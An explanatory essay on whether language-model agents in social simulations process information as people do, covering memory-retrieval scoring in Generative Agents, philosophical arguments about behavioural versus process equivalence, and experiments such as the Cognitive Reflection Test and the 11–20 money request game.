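# Whether Language-Model Agents Process Information as People Do, and How Simulations Can Test It

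## What an LLM agent is and what "processing information like a human" could mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts how it will continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Social scientists also use them to run agents in a simulated town, market or social network. They give each agent a description of a person to represent and watch what the population does. These simulations appeal to researchers because human participants cost money, representative samples are hard to assemble, and some people invited to take part never answer. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list these problems and add that a simulation could try out a large policy change, or replay a historical situation, before or without involving real people.

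The plan works only if the simulated people can stand in for real ones. This could mean that the simulated town produces the same totals as a real town, or that each simulated resident takes in, remembers and weighs a piece of news much as a person would. Telling these two meanings apart requires some knowledge of how such an agent works.

### From hand-written rules to language models

Simulated societies are older than language models. In an agent-based model, the modeller writes each agent's rules by hand and a computer simulates many agents following them at once. In a model of rumours, the only rule might be that an agent that hears a rumour from two neighbours repeats it to each of its other neighbours with probability 0.3. Anyone can read that rule, change the probability and run the model again. But the agent can only follow its rules, so it will treat a rumour about a flood exactly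 like one about a divorce unless the modeller anticipated the difference and wrote a rule for it.

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) argues that scripted characters in video games such as The Sims are limited because no author can write out every interaction that an open world allows, and a character cannot carry out a procedure that is missing from its script. Richer designs had similar problems. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Soar, a program whose memory stores follow psychological theories, needed many rules in advance and worked only where logical statements could describe the task.

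A generative agent-based model replaces some or all of the hand-written rules with a language model. The modeller describes the situation in ordinary words and the language model supplies the response, so agents can respond to situations that nobody scripted and can talk to one another. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, searched one research database in August 2026 and found 1,266 records on the subject since 2023, but only 68 passed their screening for working simulations of interacting agents. The largest platforms they describe run more than 10,000 agents. In these models, the rule is encoded in billions of numerical weights, so a modeller cannot inspect or constrain it as they could a written equation.

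### Predicting the next word

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run the model over a large body of text and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The model learns a probability for every possible next token, written P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

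*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers an explanation of why learning to predict text might help a model simulate people. Much text is about people. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A good continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants, so a model that predicts such stories well must capture some of this, much as an author does. In the later stage, post-training, developers adjust the model's weights on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. On this view, post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the model can already write. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the view is.

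The second stage of training can both help and hurt a simulation. A researcher may ask a commercial model to play a grumpy shopkeeper, but its developers have tuned it to be pleasant. Anthis and colleagues warn that such tuning can make simulated people unrealistically agreeable.

The first stage also affects a model's answers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in text. People also miscount, but they are unlikely to do so for that reason.

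### The loop that makes a model into an agent

A language model by itself keeps nothing between calls. An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly gives the model a description of a situation and carries out the action it returns. On each pass, the program collects an observation, retrieves related memories, and combines both with the persona, the text describing whom the agent represents. It sends this prompt to the model, picks an action out of the reply, carries it out, and stores what happened. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, rank such systems on six levels, from a tool without memory to a large adaptive society. The top two levels are multi-agent simulations, in which many agents interact.

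The agent is therefore the model plus the program around it, and a human-looking (or inhuman-looking) result can come from either.

Generative Agents, which Park and colleagues built in 2023 on the now long-superseded model gpt-3.5-turbo, is the design that many later simulations copied. Its 25 agents lived in a cartoon town, Smallville. Each started with one paragraph about a job, a family and some neighbours, which the program split into the agent's first memories. Everything the agent perceived afterwards went into a memory stream, a time-stamped list of plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". The stream soon outgrew what a prompt could hold, so the program scored every memory and kept the best:

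score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, which leaves about 43% after a week. The language model rates importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up) when the memory is new. For relevance, the program turns the memory and the current situation into vectors (lists of numbers) and measures how similar their directions are. It rescales each score to between 0 and 1 before adding them. The general formula allows a different weight for each score, but Park and colleagues set all the weights to 1.

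The program also produced reflections two or three times a game day, whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150. It gave the model the latest 100 records and prompted it for high-level questions that could be answered from them. It then retrieved memories for each question, prompted the model for general conclusions, and stored these in the stream as new memories. Reflections changed how an agent called Klaus answered when asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. Without them, he chose a dormitory neighbour he saw often but only in passing, whereas with them he chose a fellow student who shared his interest in research. The program also stored plans in the stream, because an agent without them would eat lunch at 12:00, at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

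Park and colleagues wanted behaviour that human judges would find believable, which is a lower standard than accuracy about people, but their design has lasted. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring scheme, and *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still uses the cycle of perceiving, storing, retrieving, reflecting and planning. Newer agents may also keep files of notes or compress a long history into a summary.

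### One rumour, one round

Ines is an invented agent whose persona is a baker in a town with one large mill. ("Hear" and "decide" are shorthand here for what the program does.) The agent Tom comes into the bakery, and the model has him say that the mill will close in the spring. The simulation passes that sentence to Ines's program, which stores it and scores the older memories against it. Suppose the prompt has room for two of four candidate memories, which have the rescaled values below.

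| Stored memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday Eva feared for her job at the mill | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.29 |
| Ines's brother drives a lorry for the mill | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.98 |
| A month ago Tom said the school would close; it stayed open | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| An hour ago Ines wiped the counter | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The program adds Eva's worry and the brother's job to the prompt. It leaves out the record that bears on whether to believe Tom, because that record is old and has not been retrieved since it was stored. The prompt contains the persona, the time, Tom's remark, the two memories and a question about whether and how Ines should react. The model replies that Ines would warn Eva this afternoon. The program rewrites the afternoon's plan, moves Ines's figure to Eva's house and calls the model again to write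 what Ines says. Eva's program stores those words as an observation, and the same process begins for Eva. News that an agent called Sam was running for mayor spread through Smallville in much this way, although the code contained no rule for spreading news.

If the programmer sets the weight on recency to zero, the school story (1.45) replaces Eva's worry (1.40) in the prompt. The prompt then contains a reason to doubt Tom, and Ines may well keep quiet. Whether the rumour spreads therefore depends in part on the weights the programmer chose.

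### The same rumour in a person

A human baker in the same shop may miss Tom's remark while busy counting change. In the standard picture, which Finley (2025) sets out in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, the senses hold a nearly complete copy of the scene very briefly, for some hundreds of milliseconds in the case of vision. Attention passes part of it on and the rest is lost. The review *Visual memory* likewise treats attentional selection as necessary for getting anything into visual working memory. The Smallville server instead sent each agent every event within a fixed distance, as finished sentences. Language models do contain a mechanism called attention, but it weights text that is already in the prompt.

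What the baker notices enters working memory, which holds about three to five chunks of information for some 15 to 20 seconds unless the baker rehearses them. The agent's nearest equivalent is the context window, the text a model can take in at once, which is vastly larger. Anthropic reports that recall gets less accurate as the window fills, and compares this with the limits of human working memory. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that a longer window alone does not eliminate interference, in which earlier items disturb the recall of later ones.

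Encoding, the step into long-term memory, differs more sharply. How well the baker retains the rumour depends on how the baker handles it, such as repeating it by rote or connecting it with things already known. The agent's program appends a sentence to a file, where the text stays the same and only its rank in later searches changes.

Retrieval brings stored information back into the baker's working memory, though it may not match the original event well. The agent retrieves word-for-word records, ranked by a formula. Designers often call the store of these records "episodic memory", and Sumers and colleagues trace such labels through Soar to the psychology of the 1960s and 1970s. Because engineers borrowed the name on purpose, it is weak evidence that the agent's process resembles the human one. Taillandier and colleagues note a practical difference, which is that a search by similarity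 of meaning does not identify which memory is causally relevant or which promise still binds.

The baker then has to decide. *Response time models separate single- and dual-process accounts of memory-based decisions* explains a popular family of models that treat this as a noisy running tally. Pieces of evidence come back from memory one after another, each pushing the tally towards telling Eva or towards silence, and the baker acts once it crosses a threshold. A higher threshold makes choices slower and more consistent. People also tend to favour options they remember more vividly, according to *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices*. Ines's program has no tally. It gives the model all the retrieved text at once, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program draws one. The model might still do something equivalent to a tally internally,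 but the program's design gives no reason to assume so.

### Four readings of the claim

The statement that agents process information like people has at least four readings, so none of these differences refutes it. Each reading would require a study to compare something different with its human baseline, the human data against which researchers check a simulation.

The least demanding is an average match: agents and humans give the same mean result. If people tell three neighbours about the mill on average, and so do the agents, the averages match. Evidence of roughly this kind can be impressive. Anthis and colleagues cite a test on 70 preregistered American experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects, after a correction for measurement error. (Strictly, this means that the predictions rose and fell with the human effects, which is a little less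 than getting each mean right.)

But suppose that half of the people tell nobody and the other half tell six neighbours, while every agent tells exactly three. The two towns have the same mean but behave differently. For a distribution match, agents must also vary as much as people do and in the same pattern, and language models have a poor record on this. In one game that Anthis and colleagues describe, each player names a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. People's choices spread widely around a median of 17, while the language models tested almost always answered 19 or 20.

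Even a perfect match between the agents' distribution and the human one covers only one situation. Suppose everyone in town learns that Tom was wrong about the school, and people now tell half as many neighbours. Agents that drew their numbers at random from the old human distribution would have matched it exactly, but they would still tell as many neighbours as before. A rule match means that agents and humans change their behaviour in the same way when the situation changes, so a study has to change the situation to find one.

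The last kind is a process match, in which the internal steps that produce the behaviour correspond at a stated level of description. Ku and colleagues use the three levels of the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries them out. A brain and a computer chip have different machinery, so the interesting claim is usually about the procedures. The other kinds of match do not establish a process match, because different procedures can produce the same behaviour. Modellers call this equifinality, and Taillandier and colleagues think it is harder to deal with when the rules are hidden in a language model. A process match does not guarantee the other kinds either. An agent could weigh evidence just as people do and still differ from the human average because its persona supplied the wrong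 memories.

Errors on a task may not reveal the procedure that produced them. In a memory task called N-back, the goal is to say whether the current item is the same as the one N places earlier. Language models, like people, do worse as N grows and are misled most by a matching item next to the correct position. This could happen because the model's attention lands on the wrong item, or because it lands on the right item but the other items corrupt the decision. To choose between these explanations, Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked inside 15 fairly small models (70 million to 14 billion parameters) and found attention on the right item in most of the matches they missed. That favours corruption by competing items, which is also one of the standing explanations for the limits on human working memory.

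## Whether matching behaviour shows a matching process

Gong had to look inside the models because their errors in the N-back task fitted two different procedures. Most studies of LLM agents only compare outputs with a human baseline, so anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about process from them needs an argument. The usual one goes like this:

1. LLM agents reproduce human behaviour over many tasks.
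2. The best explanation of this is that agents and people share a process.
3. So agents and people probably share a process.

Arguing from matching behaviour to a shared process is an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor diagnoses measles from a rash and a fever. Such an inference can support a conclusion without proving it. Its strength here depends on how much behaviour really matches, and on whether something other than a shared process would explain the match equally well.

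### How much has to match

"Reproduce" could mean an average match, a distribution match or a rule match, and a match on one version of a task may not hold on the next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes an example with GPT-3, a model from 2020. Michal Kosinski found that it did about as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief tasks, which test whether someone can work out that another person believes something untrue. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the tasks, and the models did much worse, although the tasks still required working out a false belief. Newer models may well cope with Ullman's versions, but the case shows that a claim of human-like behaviour may hold only for the versions of a task that were tested.

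According to Craver's *When mechanistic models explain*, success over only a narrow range of conditions is one sign that a model merely imitates its target. But success over a wide range does not guarantee that the model works as its target does. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicts where the planets will appear in the night sky, although the planets do not move that way.

### Other ways to get the same behaviour

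Craver also gives the example of a slide rule, which is made of two sticks with logarithmic scales. Sliding one stick along the other adds two lengths, and because log(a × b) = log a + log b, the number at the end of the combined length is the product. To multiply 2 by 3, the user adds a length of 0.301 (the logarithm of 2) to a length of 0.477 (the logarithm of 3) and reads off 6 at 0.778. Someone who saw only the answers, rounded to two digits, could not tell whether they came from a slide rule or a schoolchild. But a slide rule does not recall times tables or carry digits, as most people do when they multiply.

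In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Block imagined a machine that could hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers first list every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep those replies consistent, they might base them all on one person. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The person types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine only searches the list and prints what it finds. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

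Block assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences an hour, so the list would contain (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. This doesn't affect Block's argument, because a claim about the concept of intelligence needs only a machine that is logically possible. But the claim about LLM agents is empirical, so the size matters. No computer could store such a list, so a language model that talks sensibly about anything for an hour must be doing something else for much of the time. It could still rely partly on stored answers. Block also suggests a hybrid that stores a modest number of conversations and uses tricks for everything else. A model that recalls a famous experiment from its training data but handles unfamiliar situations in some other way would be similar.

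The most serious rival explanation is more mundane: developers trained the models on human text, so we should expect some resemblance whatever goes on inside. Bayes' rule shows what this does to the evidence:

odds of a shared process after the match = odds before × P(match | shared process) / P(match | different process)

Training on human text makes a model much more likely to match people's behaviour even if it uses a different process, so a match is weaker evidence of a shared one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared process would produce the match with probability 0.9. If a different process would produce it with probability 0.01, the match multiplies the odds of a shared process by 90. If training raises that 0.01 to 0.6, the match multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The model may still share the process, since one way to predict what people write is to go through the same steps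 as they do.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make this point against Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of crediting a machine with human-like mechanisms because it matches human performance, and then explaining its output with the theory that explains the human output. Suppose that Ines, the simulated baker, passes on fewer rumours late in the day. A psychologist might attribute the same change in a real baker to tiredness. It would be an ascription fallacy to conclude that Ines was tired, because her prompt gave the time as 11 p.m. and the model may have been following a pattern in stories, where people tend to be in bed by then.

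Da Pelo and colleagues trace the idea to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), who make a much stronger claim. They divide human judgement into seven stages and find that people and language models diverge at every one. People perceive a scene, make sense of it as a situation, draw on experience, have goals, reason about causes, notice when they are unsure, and care about the outcome. They argue that a model has only text, tokens and statistical association instead, and that making it larger brings its outputs closer to ours without bringing its process any closer.

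Some of these differences are hard to dispute, such as the fact that Ines has no rent to pay. But predicting the next token does not rule out a model's having representations of causes or an internal signal of uncertainty. Millière and Buckner call the inference that it does a re-description fallacy, because describing a network as predicting tokens or multiplying matrices leaves open which mechanisms inside it produce the predictions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves want researchers to test how models handle uncertainty and whether the models' conclusions follow interventions or surface associations, which seems the better way to settle the matter. Their point about experience also applies only to the model, and an agent's program can at least supply a dated record of events.

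### Similar at which level

Whether two systems, such as a slide rule and a schoolchild, share a process depends on the level of detail at which we compare them. Marr's three levels (problem, procedure and machinery) help specify that detail. Egan's *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* illustrates the first, which Marr called the computational level, with his theory of how we see edges. At this level, the theory specifies which function the visual system computes and why computing it is useful. The system smooths the light intensities across the retina and calculates how they change from point to point. This is useful because, in our world, sharp changes in intensity often occur at the boundaries of objects.

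| Marr's level | A person multiplying 23 by 14 | A slide rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: which function? | The product, 322 | The product, roughly 322 |
| Algorithmic: by which steps? | Recall single-digit products, carry, add | Add two lengths proportional to logarithms |
| Implementation: in what material? | Nerve cells | Wood or plastic |

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew much the same distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The schoolchild and the slide rule are at most weakly equivalent. A person and a computer could in principle be strongly equivalent, because the definition doesn't require them to be made of the same material.

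Behaviour can provide some evidence about strong equivalence if researchers record more than the answers. When multiplying, a child takes longer with longer numbers and tends to make mistakes when carrying, while a slide-rule user makes small reading errors that grow in proportion to the product. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore include error patterns and response times alongside accuracy in their Minimal Cognitive Grid, a scheme for scoring how plausible a model is as an account of cognition. Response times are hard to interpret for LLM agents, though, because they depend on the hardware and on how much text the model writes.

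An agent also can't be expected to resemble a person in every respect. Da Pelo and colleagues quote Pylyshyn's observation that a model under no restrictions could be any program, while one under every possible restriction would be a whole human being. For a simulated town, the useful level is usually a coarse version of the algorithmic one, which covers what information an agent picks up, how much each piece counts, and what would change the decision. On the mill rumour, Ines and a human baker might both discount news from an unreliable source but differ in whether they consider the evidence piece by piece or all at once.

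### What supports the inference

Functionalism, a view in the philosophy of mind that began with Hilary Putnam around 1960, holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role. Worry about a job, for example, is whatever state results from bad news about the employer, combines with other beliefs and wishes, and leads to actions like warning Eva. On this view the material makes no difference, so the fact that an LLM agent runs on chips is not an objection to the claim.

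But functionalism requires more than matching behaviour. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists accuse behaviourists, who define mental states by behaviour alone, of ascribing mental properties to things that lack them. A functionalist would still want to know whether something inside the agent plays the role of worry. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term more loosely when they call Centaur's developers functionalists, because they are criticising the radical version, which requires only equivalent inputs and outputs.

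A better argument for taking behaviour seriously is that psychologists routinely use it to infer mental processes. They support the theory that people decide by accumulating evidence up to a threshold with data on choices and response times, although nobody has observed the process directly. It would be odd to give such data weight for a person and none for a machine. Millière and Buckner reply that tests of people rest on background knowledge about people. We have independent reasons to think that humans have a capacity for understanding other minds, because it appears early in childhood and can vary separately from general intelligence. A child's success on a false-belief task is consistent with this knowledge. GPT-3 had almost certainly met such tasks in its training data, so the same score was weaker evidence of that capacity. This seems right, but it is a reason to collect background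 knowledge about models, and behaviour can still count as some evidence until we have it.

Matching behaviour is stronger evidence of a shared process when the match is broader. Craver points out that fewer models fit a phenomenon when we describe it in more detail. The slide rule no longer fits once the task includes addition. A store of famous experiments fails when the experiment is new, and agents that copy an old human distribution fail when the situation changes. If agents kept matching people through changes like these, including their errors, denying a shared process would require more and more special assumptions. This is probably the best argument for the second premise, but it only works against rivals that somebody has thought to test, and more than one procedure may still fit the behaviour.

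Mismatches can mislead as well. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, accept that people are often too quick to see themselves in language models, but argue that there is also an opposite bias, which takes two forms. One is what they call auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something incidental may have interfered. For instance, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested grammar in two ways. They prompted a model to say which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. The second method often produced better results, because the first also required the model to judge grammar explicitly.

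Comparisons with people can also be unfair to the models. In one study of sentences nested inside other sentences, people beat the models, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that cannot answer a false-belief test in the required format may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against treating human errors as slips but model errors as incompetence. In a simulation, the problem may lie outside the model. If Ines spreads Tom's rumour because her program failed to retrieve the story about the school, we learn little about how the model would have weighed that story.

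The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that solving a problem shows real competence only if it is done the way humans do it. Block had already rejected a similar view. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and argued that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide they were not intelligent because their psychology worked quite differently from ours.

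All this defends the competence of language models, but the claim about simulations is that the models are like us. A Martian might understand a rumour well and still react differently from a person when the source turns out to be unreliable. The defence also somewhat weakens the second premise. If there are many good non-human ways to do a task, as Millière and Rathkopf argue, then doing it well is weaker evidence of doing it the human way.

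### Parts, and the labels on them

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) argues that a model explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping between the model's elements and those of the real mechanism. The model's variables should correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables should correspond to causal relations between those parts. To treat the recency score in Ines's program as an explanation of a human baker's recall, a modeller would have to find something in the baker that fades in a similar way and has a similar effect.

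Egan thinks this is too strict as a general rule. Marr's theory specifies which function the visual system computes without identifying which nerve cells correspond to its variables, yet it helps us understand how we see edges and predicts what will happen with new images. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* likewise holds that a psychological model can be complete without a mapping onto a neural one. The disagreement matters less for social simulation, because the relevant parts there are mostly people, messages and feeds, which a modeller can try to map without knowing anything about neurons.

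Egan also separates a computation from our interpretation of it. On her account, a device computes addition if we can map its physical states to numbers so that the state for n, followed by the state for m, causes the state for n + m. The function a device computes depends on this mapping. If the slide rule's two sticks had evenly spaced marks instead of logarithmic ones, the same sliding would add numbers instead of multiplying them.

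*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) applies this to LLM agents, using Egan's terms "theory proper" and "intentional gloss". The theory proper covers the function the system computes and how it computes it. For an LLM agent, the function is a probability distribution over the next token, given the text so far. The gloss is the modeller's description of this computation as a baker worrying about her brother's job. The gloss may be useful and even correct, but the computation does not guarantee it. The modeller has to justify it separately, and giving the agent a baker's name and memories does not do so.

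### A scale for simulations

Zhao and colleagues use these ideas to grade whole simulations. They describe a model as M = (S, T, I, E), where S is the simulation, T is the target phenomenon, I is the modeller's intent (a hypothesis and a mapping from parts of the simulation to parts of the world), and E is the evidence. Their Mechanism Plausibility Scale has four levels, each of which adds one of these elements. Their running example is a simulation of opinions on a social platform.

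| Level | What it adds | On the social platform | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S, a working simulation | Agents post, reply and share while the researchers look on | A demonstration of the technique |
| 1 | T, a target that researchers can measure | The agents polarise: their sentiment scores cluster over time | The pattern can arise, and may do so again under similar conditions |
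| 2 | I, a hypothesis and a mapping | Agents engage with posts that fit their views, and the feed amplifies popular posts; agents stand for users | A possible explanation that a test could refute |
| 3 | E, evidence | Initial views come from a regional survey, the feed copies a documented ranking function, and weaker amplification reduces polarisation | A plausible explanation, as strong as the evidence |

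Level Ω, above these, is an imaginary simulation known beyond doubt to capture every mechanism behind the phenomenon. Zhao and colleagues think nobody can reach it, because researchers can't tell which part is at fault when a simulation disagrees with the data, and each mechanism they confirm raises new questions about how its own parts work.

Level 1 covers much of what people do with LLM agents, including some methods that would not be acceptable at higher levels. For example, a modeller can produce polarisation just by writing "you despise the other side" into every prompt. That is fine if the aim is only to produce the pattern, but a modeller who wants to explain polarisation has to say whether the prompt forces the result or represents something about real users.

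A Level 1 simulation may still make good predictions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a falling barometer, which predicts a storm but does not explain it. Zhao and colleagues say that models of this kind cannot test what would happen under different conditions, because they lack the relevant causal structure. Craver allows that they can usually answer some what-if questions, which seems more reasonable. If a simulation has matched people through ten changes to a feed, there is some reason to trust it on a similar eleventh change, but not much reason to trust it on a very different one.

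The scale grades the explanation of a social pattern, so even a high grade may be little evidence of what goes on inside an agent. On the imaginary platform, the evidence at Level 3 is mostly about the survey and the feed. Perhaps any agent that clicks on what it agrees with would polarise under that feed. Mapping agents to users also assumes that the model's training data contain the relevant patterns of human behaviour, which Zhao and colleagues say researchers must check for each subject. They also criticise the opposite mistake, in which researchers treat evidence that single agents work well as support for what the whole society does.

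### Whether "pattern-matching" excludes real processing

People who doubt that agents process information often say that a language model is "just pattern-matching". This can mean that the model learned from patterns in text, which is true of every language model. It can also mean that the model answers from regularities in text without using the features of the situation that should decide the answer. This second claim may be true of some answers and false of others, and it does not follow from the first.

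A network trained to add hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, could memorise the answers or learn a general procedure. There are 144 possible sums of two hours. If we train the network on 100 of them, it will fail on most of the other 44 if it has only memorised answers, but get them right if it has found a general procedure. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on sums of this kind. The networks memorised answers and also formed a general circuit, which the memorised answers interfered with until later training removed them. Other researchers found that a fully trained network can contain several circuits for the same task, some more general than others. So a network can learn a real procedure from patterns and have a partial lookup table alongside it.

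Large models seem to mix recall with general procedures too. How accurately GPT-4 counted letters depended on how common the right number was, but it probably wasn't relying on recall alone. Some internal components, such as induction heads, continue a repeated sequence even when the sequence is new to the model. This is pattern-matching in the everyday sense, but it is also a general procedure.

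Testing what an answer depends on is therefore more useful. A researcher could add to Ines's prompt that Tom was wrong about the school, and see whether she becomes more cautious about the mill. The researcher could then keep the facts the same and change Tom's name and the wording. If Tom's mistake affects her decision but his name and the wording do not, she is using his record, as she should, however the model came to do so.

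She might still not be using it as a person would. The general circuit in Nanda's networks turned the numbers into sines and cosines and combined them with trigonometric identities. This method works for every sum on the clock, but people don't use it to work out when a five-hour train journey will end.

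## Single agents in psychology and economics experiments

Psychologists have devised many questions whose answers reveal something about how a person reached them. The Cognitive Reflection Test, for example, measures how often people check a tempting first answer. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, the answer that comes to mind first. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost only 90 cents more.

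*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) found that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on many written problems from psychology. But small changes to a problem could make its answers far worse, and it failed badly at causal reasoning.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) tested models on the Cognitive Reflection Test and on semantic illusions, which are questions with a false detail that people tend to overlook. An example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", where the false detail is Moses, since the ark was Noah's. GPT-3 made the mistakes that people make. By 2023 this resemblance had gone, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had learned to avoid the mistakes and answered in what Hagendorff and colleagues call a "hyperrational" manner.

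### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

If a person and a calculator both get 322 for 23 × 14, we learn little about whether they work alike, because every sound method gives that answer. But there are many possible wrong answers, so two systems that work differently have no particular reason to make the same mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with the human process answers "10 cents" half the time and "5 cents" the other half, while a competent system with a different process answers "5 cents" 95% of the time and "10 cents" 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an answer of "5 cents" multiplies the odds of a shared process by 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.5, while an answer of "10 cents" multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.01, or 50.

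When a language model makes the same mistake as people, it may have copied the mistake from its training text. Books and web pages describe the bat-and-ball problem along with its tempting wrong answer, so a model could produce "10 cents" because the phrase often follows the question. This possibility weakens the evidence that the model processes information as people do, and training on human text weakens the evidence from other matching behaviour in the same way. A shared mistake is therefore most informative when the training text does not describe it, for example because the problem is new.

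Models do not automatically reproduce every mistake that people have written about, though. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 showed the distance effect, in which numbers are harder to compare when they are close together, but not anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The paper covers only GPT-3, but anchoring is among the most famous biases in psychology, so copying from human writing cannot fully explain which human effects models show.

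### The 11–20 game

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, wanted a test that models were unlikely to have memorised, so they chose a game that Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, had designed to show how many steps ahead people think. In this game, which Anthis and colleagues describe, each player asks for 11 to 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one less than the opponent's. The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the opponent to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

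Game theory predicts a mixture of requests in which no player can gain by switching, called a Nash equilibrium. Asking for 20 pays 20 for certain. Asking for 19 pays 19, plus 20 if the opponent asks for 20, so the two requests pay equally well on average when 19 + 20 × P(20) = 20, which makes P(20) 5%. The same sum for 18 makes P(19) 10%, and so on until the probabilities run out at 15. Arad and Rubinstein compared this prediction with the choices of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv:

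| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Three-quarters of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, which are one to three steps down from 20. Most of them said they had reasoned down from 20 in steps, while students who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed. A person's choice in this game is therefore fairly good evidence of how they made it.

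In early 2024, Gao and colleagues ran eight models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 1,000 separate sessions each to test whether the distribution of their answers matched the students'. None of the models matched it. The more advanced ones mostly answered 20 or 19, which takes at most one step of reasoning, while GPT-3.5 spread its answers more widely than the students did.

Two variants of the game also test whether the models follow the same rule as people. In the first, asking for 20 also wins the bonus if the opponent asks for 11. This moved people towards 19 and GPT-3.5 towards 12, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers. In the second, any request below 20 costs the same three shekels, and the choices of people, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus hardly changed. This is weak evidence of a shared rule, because the same two models also didn't change their answers in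 the first variant, where people did.

The models also explained their choices poorly. GPT-4 attributed its choice of 19 to loss aversion but did not choose a lower number when the loss was fixed. Both Claude 3 models sometimes misread the bonus as going to the player who asked for one shekel *more*. Such a misreading could hide an ability the model has, but the students' explanations would not lead us to expect this mistake.

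Gao and colleagues then prompted each model 100 times for the rules of the game and got almost no correct answers. For the beauty contest, an older and more famous game that tests the same kind of reasoning, 75% to 100% of the answers were correct. Other researchers had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. The contrast suggests that memory partly explains this result, although the games differ in other ways and a model may know a game's rules without knowing how people play it.

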